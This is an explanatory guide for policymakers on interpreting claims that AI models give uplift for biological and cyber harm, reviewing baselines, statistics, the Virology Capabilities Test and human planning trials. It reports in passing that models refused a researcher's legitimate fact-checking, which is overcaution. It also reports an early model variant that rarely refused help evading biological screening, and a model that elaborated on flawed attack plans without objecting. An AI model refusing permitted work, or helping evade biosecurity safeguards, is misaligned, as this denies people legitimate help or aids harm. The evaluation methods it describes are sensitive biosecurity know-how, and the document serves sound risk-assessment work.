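# How policymakers should read contested claims that an AI model provides uplift

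## What a claim of uplift says

In AI policy, uplift is the extra ability that people have with an AI model compared with similar people without it. The term can apply to any skill, but officials mostly encounter it in claims about harm, for example, that a chatbot would help someone with little training plan a biological or chemical attack, or help a moderately skilled hacker break into a company's network. These claims are mainly about large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to answer questions and write code, and increasingly carry out long computer tasks on their own.

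A finding of uplift can delay a model's release or change its terms, because many developers have said they will apply stronger safeguards once a model reaches a set level of ability, called a capability threshold. The same evidence matters to lawmakers who write safety and disclosure laws, trade officials who weigh export rules, and agencies that set spending on biosecurity and network defence. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 people who run uplift studies, reports that decision-makers increasingly rely on these studies but that the published results often leave out key details of method.

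People also use "uplift" to mean different things. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists some of these meanings. Researchers at RAND count any gain in human performance from AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, meant help for bad actors with harmful tasks. OpenAI has used the word for the difference between one version of a model and the next, with no human user in the comparison.

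### The six parts of a complete claim

Uplift is a comparison, so the claim "this model provides uplift" is incomplete until someone names the people, the task, the baseline (what the model is compared with), the model and its safeguards, the size of the effect, and the date. For example, a complete claim about an invented radio repair trial would be that in May 2026, among adults who had never opened a radio, 80 of 100 with access to a certain model with its refusals turned off fixed a broken radio in an afternoon, compared with 40 of 100 who had only a search engine. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* contains a one-sentence template with much the same slots, and treats a claim that doesn't fit it as a likely case of overreach.

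"Novice" has no standard meaning, so a claim of uplift for novices needs to describe the people tested. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) set separate criteria for participants in each of the four CBRN fields (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Their biology participants needed at least one college-level course in a subject such as microbiology or genetics, but could not have finished a degree in the life sciences. They set no minimum for the nuclear scenarios. Skill with AI matters as well. An interviewee from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that someone who had never used generative AI would probably show little uplift, but might succeed after six months of learning to use it.

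The task can be anything from a multiple-choice quiz to weeks of laboratory work. Gupta and colleagues asked for written plans, which specialists graded without knowing who had used the model. They distinguished help with writing a new plan from help with improving an existing one, because a model could be good at one and poor at the other. Researchers usually have to pick one route to a harmful outcome to study, and one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that finding no uplift on that route does not rule out uplift on others. Another interviewee complained that system cards, the reports developers publish on a model's abilities, tests and risks, often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took an exam or wrote a plan.

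Knowing a model's name is not enough to know what people actually used. Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring that limit harmful help, and researchers often turn them off to measure the most a model could contribute. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes planning trials in which participants used a version of the company's Claude model without safeguards. Such results apply to attackers who have got past the safeguards or never faced any. Results also depend on elicitation, which is the effort and skill that testers put into getting a model's best performance. Products can also change while keeping the same name. A cybersecurity researcher told Paskov and colleagues that one model had begun to refuse far more often after an update.

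The date matters because both models and users improve. A 2023 experiment found no statistically significant difference between attack plans people wrote with AI and those they wrote with the internet alone. Anthropic ran a similar experiment with its 2025 models and found that people who had the model scored much higher and made far fewer critical errors. The two results are compatible because they concern different models.

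Published claims often leave out the sample size or the size of the effect. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) tabulated nine public evaluations of harmful tasks. Four gave no sample size, and four reported only that the effect was not significant, without giving its size.

### Which baseline

The baseline changes the answer more than any of the other five parts. Suppose the radio example also included a group of 100 people who used last year's best open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and 78 of them succeeded. The new model would double the success rate compared with a search engine, from 40 to 80 in 100, but would barely raise it compared with the open-weight model, from 78 to 80. A developer and a critic could each accurately quote a different one of these comparisons about the same model.

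OpenAI made the narrower comparison when it released its own open-weight model. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company retrained the larger model as an attacker might, to bring out its abilities in biology. On most tests, at least one existing open model came close to that performance without such retraining, and OpenAI concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do. The tests scored models working alone, so they bear on uplift only indirectly, but the same reasoning applies to it.

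This is the idea of marginal risk, which *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines as the added risk of misuse beyond that from closed models or existing technology such as web search. The paper reviewed seven kinds of misuse and found that past studies had mostly not assessed marginal risk clearly. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) reports that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with what is already available.

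*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the only baseline could let total risk grow exponentially, because every release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose each new model adds four repaired radios per hundred people over the model before it. Each developer would report little uplift, but after ten releases the success rate would have risen from 40 to 80 percent. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called this the "boiling frog" problem. The objection is serious, and it is strongest for open-weight models, since a developer can withdraw a closed model but cannot recall copies that people have downloaded.

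The right baseline depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to allow another release needs to know what it adds to what is already available, while someone setting a biosecurity budget needs to know the total uplift since people had only a search engine, whichever company caused it. Reporting uplift against both the current baseline and one fixed at a stated date would serve both purposes.

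The free alternatives also improve quickly. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found that the best open-weight models it tested in mid-2026 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *Open-weight models* a cyber lag of six to seven months as of October 2026 and an average lag in general ability of four months since January. So a developer's claim that a closed model offers something no free model does may stop being true within a year. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare.

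The old baseline of "the internet alone" is getting harder to arrange. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, points out that search engines now have AI built in and that people in the comparison group can use a commercial chatbot after hours. If AI helps with the task, both problems make uplift look smaller than it is. The difficulty is greater in software. *Cyborg evals*, a forum post, cites a survey by the evaluation group METR in which 30% to 50% of developers said they were holding back some tasks from a study because they did not want to do them without AI. The post proposes comparing people who use the current model with people who use the next one. That would measure what each new model adds, but it would have the boiling-frog problem, in which each increase looks small even as the total grows large.

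A human expert is a different baseline. Comparing an assisted novice with an expert shows whether the novice matches people who already had the skill. A novice can gain a great deal and still fall well short of that level.

### Ability, willingness, uplift and risk

News reports often confuse four things: what a model can do alone, what it will do when asked, what it adds to a person's ability, and how likely harm is.

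A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions or tasks, measures a model's ability. When AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had ever seen, it was describing models working without a human partner. High ability does not always produce uplift. Gupta and colleagues found expert-quality instructions across their four fields, but confirmed a material improvement over public tools only in the radiological one. Some of the information may have been easy to find anyway, or participants may have failed to use it.

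Vaccaro and colleagues want every uplift study to test people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. If people with the model do no better than the model alone, they are probably just passing on its output. That still counts as uplift, and it may be the more worrying kind for security, because the user's skill no longer matters.

A model's willingness to help depends on training and filters, and it can change while ability stays the same. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity group SecureBio tested several variants of one underlying model. With the outer filters off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help in getting round biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout. Open-weight models can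 be highly capable and refuse very little. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, a Chinese model a few months behind the leaders, refused none of the offensive-cyber or sensitive biology tasks.

Risk also depends on who wants to cause harm, whether they can get materials, how long they persist and who might stop them. Anthropic calls AI-assisted biological attack a low-probability, high-impact scenario, and describes its written planning trials as imperfect proxies for a real attack. It nevertheless applied stronger safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it "could no longer confidently rule out" meaningful help to people with basic scientific training. Anthropic made that decision under uncertainty, so a headline announcing that the model could help amateurs build weapons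 would have reported a finding of uplift when Anthropic had only failed to rule it out.

### Reading the numbers

Suppose the radio researchers run two trials, one with a hard repair and one with an easy repair, and each trial has two groups of 100 people.

| Repair | Without the model | With the model | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Extra successes per 100 people (95% confidence interval) |
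|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 2 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 2.0 (0.4 to 11) | 2 (−3 to 7) |
| Easy | 40 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 2.0 (1.5 to 2.6) | 40 (28 to 52) |

The risk ratio is the success rate with the model divided by the success rate without it. It is 2 in both trials, so "the model doubles success" is true of both. The absolute difference is 2 extra successes per 100 people in one trial (from 2 to 4) and 40 in the other (from 40 to 80). Neither figure gives the number of extra successes outside the trials, which also depends on how many people try. An extra 2 per 100 means about 200 more successes if 10,000 people try, and most likely none if five do.

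A confidence interval is the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with a study's data. For the easy repair, the interval is narrow enough to be useful, since every value in it is a substantial improvement. For the hard repair, six successes in total are too few to settle much, and the interval includes both the model cutting success by more than half and the model multiplying it by eleven.

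Statistical power is the chance that a study would detect an effect of a given size if it were real. If the true rates for the hard repair are 2% and 4%, a trial with 100 people per group would detect the difference only about one time in eight. Detecting it four times in five would take more than 1,100 people per group, compared with about two dozen for the easy repair. Real studies tend to be small. The 16 that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median sample of 110 people, and only three had more than 1,000. Harmful tasks that few people can do unaided resemble the hard repair, so small studies of them are especially likely to miss a real effect.

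This is why "no significant difference" does not mean "no difference". Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when a gap at least that large would turn up less than 5% of the time if the model had no effect. In the hard-repair trial, success doubled, but the result was not statistically significant. To support a claim that a model adds nothing important, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing, in which researchers state in advance how large an effect would matter, then check whether the data exclude effects of that size. The hard-repair data could not exclude even a fivefold increase. Conversely, a very large trial can find a statistically significant effect that is too small to matter.

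Specialists disagree about how strict statistical tests of uplift should be. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets the significance threshold for new claims at 0.5% instead of 5%, because false positives in a young field set bad precedents. Vaccaro and colleagues worry more about missing a real danger, so they keep the 5% threshold and want 95% power to detect the smallest effect of safety concern, for which they suggest a ratio of 5. If the baseline is 2 successes in 100, such a trial needs roughly 230 people per group and would detect a doubling only about one time in four. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study, rejects formal testing and argues for rich description of how people work with AI, on the ground that nobody currently needs a single yes-or-no answer. Description does help explain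 why a model helped or failed to, but Gupta and colleagues' results fed into decisions about safeguards and release, which required a yes-or-no answer.

Ratios cause two further problems. First, if nobody in the comparison group succeeds, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues propose treating that as a warning that the model has given people an ability they lacked, but in a small study it may be luck, because when none of ten people succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as one in four. Second, many published ratios compare average grades, not numbers of people who succeeded. If a plan made with the model scores 50 out of 100 and an unaided one scores 20, the ratio is 2.5, but the higher-scoring plan may still contain an error that would make it fail.

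## Biology test scores set against human experts

Much of the public evidence about AI and biological weapons comes from written tests that a model takes alone. These tests measure the model's ability, not uplift, but they are the usual source of the claim that AI "beats experts". The best-known example is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio published in April 2025 with the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* reports that all the leading developers have cited the group's tests in their model reports or risk frameworks, and that VCT came up throughout a US House committee hearing on AI and biosecurity.

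### How the test compares models with virologists

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how the group built VCT. The group recruited virologists with at least one year of graduate-level research (the average was almost six), and 68 of them wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who had written them. SecureBio then removed every question that non-experts could answer with a web search, which left 322. It also left out a small amount of material it judged too hazardous.

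SecureBio set a human baseline by giving virologists questions matched to the areas they named as their specialities. The virologists had not helped to write or review the questions they answered, according to *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers. They averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3, the leading model at the time, scored 43.8% on the whole test. Because these scores cover different sets of questions, SecureBio also compared o3 with each virologist on only the questions that person had answered, and o3 did better than 94% of the virologists.

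The 94% is therefore a ranking among the virologists who took part, not o3's accuracy, and o3 got more than half the questions wrong. The ranking also doesn't measure the margin, because a model that beat the same virologists by one question each would rank the same as one that beat them by 20.

Specialists got only about one question in five right in their own fields, partly because of the scoring rule. In the format SecureBio recommends, each question lists between four and ten statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out every correct statement and no incorrect one. Suppose a question has six statements and a virologist judges each one correctly 78% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the virologist will get the whole question right about 22% of the time (0.78⁶). A model that judges each statement correctly 90% of the time will score 53%. These figures are invented,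 but they show how all-or-nothing marking can turn a modest difference in judgement into a score more than twice as high.

Scores also depend on the answer key, which records what a few virologists agreed was the right way to solve each problem. SecureBio concluded that individual experts were worse than expected at identifying that consensus, while models were surprisingly good at it. It attributes this to models having absorbed the written knowledge of a whole field, so that asking one is a little like asking many colleagues at once. That would help someone stuck in a laboratory. But an expert who has a good reason to disagree with the consensus is marked wrong, and SecureBio noticed a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the key. These problems make it harder to say what a higher score means.

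### Scores in 2026

Models have since widened their lead over human experts. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% on VCT, higher than every expert who had taken the test. Only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had done that before. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that GPT-5.5's successor outscored every human expert on all four of the group's knowledge tests.

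Open models have also outscored the experts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which the American company Reflection AI published in November with its first open-weight model, gives results for 13 open models on the same four tests.

| Test | Subject | Experts | GPT-5.5 | Best open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting virology experiments | 22% (21% on text-only questions) | 52% | 56% (GLM-5.2, text-only questions) |
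| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory methods | 33% | 56% | 59% (Kimi K3) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with pathogens of concern | 31% | 65% | 61% (Beam) |
| World-Class Biology | Rare expert knowledge, answered in free text | 14% | 53% | 48% (Kimi K3) |

The two scores in the top row come from different sets of questions, so they do not show that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, knows more virology than GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's score comes from the original test of 322 questions, including those with images. Reflection AI tested GLM-5.2 on a revised version from July 2026, using only the 107 of its 279 questions that need no image.

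The last column matters more for judging marginal risk, because a new closed model that outscores experts on these tests is doing what free models already do.

### What can move the comparison

An expert baseline depends on how hard the experts tried. Someone with two minutes per question and a flat fee will probably do worse than someone with an hour and a bonus for each right answer. SecureBio's summary of VCT gives neither the time limit nor the pay, so it does not show whether the virologists' score of 22.1% is close to the best virologists can do.

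The number of questions each person answers also matters. Experts often take only part of a test, and a score based on a handful of questions depends mostly on luck. SecureBio found that the one expert GPT-5.5 did not outscore on World-Class Biology had answered only two questions.

The answer format can change how a model compares with experts. LAB-Bench, which the research group FutureHouse released in 2024, contains more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on practical biology. Its ProtocolQA section asks how to fix laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. AI Frontiers reports that o3 scored 78% on this section, close to the expert average of 79%. OpenAI uses a version in which models must write out their answers. The expert baseline there is 54%, and GPT-5.3 Codex, a later model than o3, scored only about 44%. Multiple-choice questions are easier because a test-taker can rule out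 bad options. Written answers are a more realistic test, since a person with a failed experiment has no list of options, but they are harder to grade. Reflection AI had three of the 13 models it was testing vote on whether each World-Class Biology answer was correct.

Material on the internet can inflate scores in two ways. If a web search turns up the answer, the test measures search skill, so SecureBio removed such questions. If the questions leak online, a model may be trained on them and reproduce the answers. This is more likely with a test that developers have used for years than with a new one.

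Refusals usually count as wrong answers, so a model can score low even when it knows the material. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on human pathogens, while GPT-5.4 refused 35%. Leaving refusals out can make scores too high, because the questions a model is willing to answer may be the easier ones. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 both scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the questions they answered, but the models did not all answer the same questions.

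Developers can also raise a score by letting the model do more computation before it answers. OpenAI says that GPT-5.5 Pro is allowed roughly ten times as much computation as GPT-Rosalind-5.5, and that this should give it the higher score in some areas. Small details of the prompt can also affect scores. Reflection AI gave its models an answer template containing a dollar sign, and some of them copied the sign into their answers, which made the software treat clear answers as missing. The company fixed this before scoring; otherwise, the results would have understated what those models knew.

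When testers give a model every advantage, comparing it with human experts is fair only if the experts also had the time, tools and motivation to do their best.

### Saturation, and what a low score could rule out

A test is saturated when the leading models score too close to the highest achievable mark for the test to distinguish them. VCT is not yet saturated, since the best models miss more than 40% of the questions. Its expert baseline, however, no longer helps distinguish models. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, even the weakest of the 13 open models scored 48%, compared with 31% for experts, so beating the experts doesn't set any of these models apart.

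RAND's *Toward Comprehensive Benchmarking of the Biological Knowledge of Frontier Large Language Models* (November 2025) brought together results from many such tests and found that leading models scored close to or above experts on much of the material. Several of the same researchers then examined what the newest models can do that earlier ones could not. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability together, to see which questions still separate one model from another. Many no longer do, but recent gains were concentrated on a set of hard tasks that still do, and the researchers think these tasks are relevant to real-world risk. An average score can hide this pattern, because a model that gains three points by solving the hardest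 problems may have changed more than one that gains ten on easy ones.

Tests like VCT were once most useful for ruling out danger. A model that cannot diagnose a failed routine experiment is unlikely to guide a beginner through a harder one, so a low score gave easy reassurance, provided that the testers had elicited the model's best work and it had not refused to answer. Leading models now score too high to give that reassurance, and this was already true when SecureBio published VCT. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the first model to beat the median virologist, had come out 14 months earlier, in February 2024.

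A high score shows that a model can answer well when an expert has written a clear question containing all the relevant details. It does not prove that the model would help a beginner, who may not notice which details matter and may be unable to tell good advice from bad or carry it out by hand. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that models from mid-2025, when o3 was outscoring virologists, frequently gave novices incorrect advice in a laboratory trial.

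SecureBio partly answers the point about beginners. It argues that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring someone to the stage where they get stuck, and that VCT covers the problems virologists think people are most likely to fail at without experienced help. This is a good reason to take the test seriously, but it is still a prediction about what people would do with a model.

### From a score to real-world risk

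In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) reviews hundreds of papers to ask what biosecurity evaluations measure and how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. Turner is a data scientist at the University of Virginia who has spent about 15 years in and around biodefence. The review covers benchmarks, trials with human participants, the screening of DNA orders, methods for removing dangerous knowledge from models, and developers' safety policies, all of which an estimate of risk would have to draw on.

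Developers' safeguards hindered Turner when he tried to use a group of AI agents to check the facts in his manuscript. Nearly every model he tried refused because of the subject, so he checked them himself. SecureBio, by contrast, tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biological content filter switched off.

In its 2025 review, SecureBio itself calls it "an open question" how scores translate into changes in real-world risk. It also learned from the virologists who took VCT that people may not use a capable model. Almost all of them expected a model with their level of skill to make them much more productive, but none of those SecureBio asked was using one at work.

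People who defend benchmarks mostly accept these limits but point to the drawbacks of the alternatives. A laboratory trial takes months and many participants. SecureBio had one week with GPT-5.5 before its release, which was long enough to run four knowledge tests and two sets of longer computer tasks. Benchmarks are also easy to repeat, so the chance variation in a model's score is small (0.3 percentage points either way for GPT-5.5 on VCT). Expert graders are a large part of the cost of other methods. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, tried using software instead of experts to grade written laboratory instructions, but said that its accuracy needed more rigorous study.

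Shared tests also let readers compare models. TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, an independent tracker, uses VCT because the major developers share it, and lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 48%. Together with o3's 43.8% and GPT-5.5's 52.0%, that score gives a rough picture of steady improvement, which one-off trials with different tasks and participants could not provide. The comparison works only while everyone uses the same questions, so the July 2026 revision of VCT breaks the series unless someone retests the older models. Brent and McKelvey (2025), who are already worried about current models, say in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that better benchmarks could help developers reduce the risk from future models before release, though they doubt that benchmarks alone would be enough.

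AI Frontiers makes the stronger claim that VCT scores are a reasonable proxy for useful virology skill and that companies should act on them without waiting for proof of harm. It objects to companies setting their threshold for concern above expert performance, because a real virologist, who has the skills to cause harm, would then count as harmless. This criticism is fair, but if people who score 22% can do the work and a model that scores 52% may not be able to talk a beginner through it, then the test misses much of what makes a virologist capable.

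The commentary's argument about timing is better. Safeguards take months to build, so a developer that waits for a laboratory trial may already have released the model. A high score is enough to justify starting work on safeguards and paying for a trial, but not to support the commentary's further claim that public models have raised biological risk "by orders of magnitude". That claim assumes that hundreds of millions of users acquire a virologist's skills by having access to a chatbot.

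## Trials in which people plan or answer questions

Testing a model alone leaves out the person who would have to use its answers. The first public studies to include people appeared in 2023, and they had no baseline. *Can Large Language Models Democratize Access to Dual-Use Biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a class exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots for an hour. The chatbots suggested pathogens and gave general guidance on obtaining them. Later that year, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues examined whether open-weight models could help people obtain pandemic pathogens by giving hackathon participants one such model and a copy trained not to refuse requests. The altered copy gave some participants nearly all the key information they were looking for.

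Neither study had a comparison group attempting the same task with only a search engine. Critics, including Kapoor and colleagues, asked what such a group would have found, since much of the relevant biology is in published papers. The two studies showed that chatbots knew about dangerous subjects and would discuss them, but without that comparison, the studies could not show uplift.

### The first controlled studies

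Two studies published in January 2024 did include a comparison group without a language model. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND formed 12 teams of three people, ranging from novices to experts, and gave them seven weeks to plan an attack, with at most 80 hours of work per person. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two language models. Specialists scored the plans for feasibility. Teams with one model scored slightly lower than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored slightly higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the specialists found major flaws in plans written with and without a model.

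RAND used the public versions of the models with their safeguards on, and participants had trouble with refusals. The result therefore describes what people could get from those products in 2023, not what the models could have provided without safeguards. The study also had only four teams in each condition, so it could reliably detect only a very large effect.

OpenAI's *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-Aided Biological Threat Creation* (2024) used more participants and a simpler design. The company recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students with at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned about half of each group to use GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the rest to use the internet alone. Participants worked through tasks covering the main stages of creating a biological threat, and graders scored their answers out of 10.

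| Average gain with GPT-4 (points out of 10) | Accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| PhD-level experts | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Students | 0.25 | 0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift", but a non-significant average doesn't justify "at most", which depends on the upper end of the confidence interval. A comparison of two groups of 25 can reliably detect only a difference of at least about 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.8 times the typical spread between individuals. A real gain of nearly one point on a 10-point scale could easily fail to reach significance.

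The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered risky questions directly, while the students used the ordinary product with its safeguards. The experts' larger gain may therefore come from their training, the unrestricted model, or chance.

These two studies were the best evidence available in early 2024. They show that the models of 2023 did not make ordinary participants competent planners, but people have often cited them as proof of a stronger claim, that chatbots add nothing to an internet search. RAND itself advised continuing to monitor the technology as it changed.

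### Anthropic's planning trials

Few developers followed. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI companies by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, lists a trial by Anthropic and none by the other six. (It does not count OpenAI's 2024 study.)

Anthropic reported that trial in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, while the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The participants came from two contracting companies. The card's account of the trial does not describe their training in biology, although Anthropic was concerned about people with a basic technical background.

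The control group averaged 25%, people with the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and people with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic gives the ratios to the control group as 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Every participant made critical errors, with or without a model.

Anthropic had judged that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable and that 5 or more would create significant additional risk. But the control group scored 25%, so even a perfect plan would have scored only four times as high, and no model could have reached 5. Anthropic's alternative threshold was a "raw uplift" of 0.8, which was attainable if it meant a score of 80% but not if it meant a gain of 80 percentage points.

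The lower mark of 2.8 was more useful, but the groups were too small to show which side of it the model was on. Anthropic reports the scores as 25% ± 13% and 63% ± 13% without defining the margins. Whether they are standard deviations, standard errors or 95% confidence limits, the true ratio could be above 2.8 or well below it. Anthropic treated the measured ratio of 2.53 as too close to the mark to rule out dangerous help.

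Anthropic then tested more skilled participants on a narrower task. For the November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, it asked people with PhD-level expertise to write a step-by-step laboratory protocol for reconstructing a virus that is difficult to work with. Participants with Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 66.8%, 1.97 times the score of the internet-only group. In an earlier trial, participants with Claude Opus 4 averaged 49.8%, 1.82 times the score of that trial's control group.

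The ratio rose only a little because the control group also scored higher. Participants in the newer trial had four days instead of two. Dividing each assisted group's score by its ratio gives control scores of about 34% in the newer trial and 27% in the earlier one. The newer ratio would have been about 2.4 if it had been calculated with the earlier control score, but Anthropic was right to compare each assisted group with people who had the same amount of time.

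Anthropic had announced before the trial that a ratio above 2 would be an important signal. The result was 1.97. According to a later card, ten people used Claude Opus 4.5 in the trial, so if one of them had scored about ten percentage points higher, the average would have been high enough for a ratio of 2. A threshold can be a sensible way to commit to a decision in advance, but nobody should treat 1.97 and 2.01 as different findings.

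Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reports a similar trial. PhD-level biologists with no background in weapons or defence wrote a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA, a task for which a published method exists. Six people had only the internet, 10 had Claude Opus 4.6, and 12 had Mythos Preview without its safeguards. Graders used a 96-point rubric with 18 critical-failure checks, each covering a mistake that would by itself make the procedure fail.

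| Model | Time allowed | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 days | 4.3 |

The newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, appears to do worse than Claude Opus 4.5, but its users had a day less, although Anthropic capped actual working time at 16 hours in both trials. The later card also lists 5.6 failures for Claude Opus 4.5, while the earlier one lists 5.8. The overall direction is still clear, and Anthropic found that the protocols written with Mythos Preview were significantly better than those from the internet-only group. None of them was complete, though. The best had two critical failures, and ten of the 12 had at least four.

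Between these cards, Anthropic tightened its threshold for a notable result from an average below 4.5 critical failures in November 2025 to one below 1.8 in April 2026. Mythos Preview's average of 4.3 would have met the old threshold but missed the new one by a wide margin. The stricter threshold is defensible, because a protocol with four fatal mistakes does not work, and Anthropic had warned in the earlier card that it might revise its thresholds. Still, someone who compared only the verdicts in the two cards would see that neither model met the threshold and miss that the threshold had changed.

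The same card describes a second trial, in which ten PhD-level biologists had up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. All ten had Mythos Preview, so there was no comparison group. "Uplift" meant the graders' opinion of how much the model had contributed. The graders judged no plan to be both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. They noticed that the model tended to elaborate on participants' unworkable ideas without objecting. In June 2026, Anthropic ran a version of the trial for Claude Mythos 5 with five teams, each with a biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but every plan still had critical gaps.

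### How a plan can score well and still fail

Graders cannot test a weapons plan by carrying it out, so they score it with a rubric, a list of things a good plan should contain, with points for each. This makes grading more consistent and lets a study measure progress long before anyone succeeds. But because a rubric adds up points, a plan can score well even if it has a single flaw that would make the whole procedure fail.

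The 18 checks in the virology trials allow a rough estimate of this. Assume, for illustration, that every check is equally hard and that passing one has no bearing on the others. An average of 8.4 failures then means that a protocol has a 46% chance of failing each check and about a 1 in 76,000 chance of passing all 18. With an average of 4.3 failures, the chance of passing all 18 is about 1 in 140. Roughly halving the number of mistakes therefore makes a flawless protocol more than 500 times as likely, but the typical protocol is still worthless. At Anthropic's newer mark of 1.8 failures, about 15% of protocols would be flawless. The true figures would differ because some people write better protocols than others, so real mistakes cluster.

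The chance of complete success can therefore rise fast while the average score makes only steady, modest gains, and most of that rise comes in the last few steps. For this kind of trial, the number of critical failures in the best plans is more informative than the ratio. The most useful figure would be the share of plans with no critical failures, which was zero in all the Anthropic trials described here.

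A plan with a critical failure does not always mean that a real attempt would fail. Anthropic's participants had days, whereas a determined group could take months, notice that something had gone wrong and try again. However, Anthropic also points out that even experts would find a perfect protocol hard to execute.

Grading also depends on a few people's judgement. Deloitte revised its rubric between two of Anthropic's trials and had to rescore an older model to keep the results comparable. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a 2026 forum post about a later model, estimates that the expert evaluations behind Anthropic's conclusion may have involved fewer than ten experts. Graders may also learn to recognise which answers were written with the model, even if they aren't told, because text written with a chatbot tends to be longer and to contain more step-by-step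 lists.

### Assisted novices and unassisted experts

The largest ratio in this literature comes from a study that used test questions rather than plans. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report that people with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than people with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). "In silico" means done on a computer. Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers, collaborated with SecureBio on the study. It covered eight sets of tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test and three others with existing expert baselines.

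The figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, and odds are right answers divided by wrong ones, so it does not mean that people with models were 4.16 times more accurate. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% without models to a little over 17% with them, which is about three and a half times as many correct answers. Out of 100 questions, people with models got roughly 12 more right, but they still got more than 80 wrong. The effect is large by any of these measures, and the interval around the odds ratio is far from 1.

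Two separate groups of people produced the results:

- Ten people without a science or engineering specialism, with degrees in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered the short questions over two months. The researchers alternated them between having models and not having them from one question to the next.
- Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming experience took on longer tasks. The researchers assigned each of them at random to have models or not, and most did a single task.

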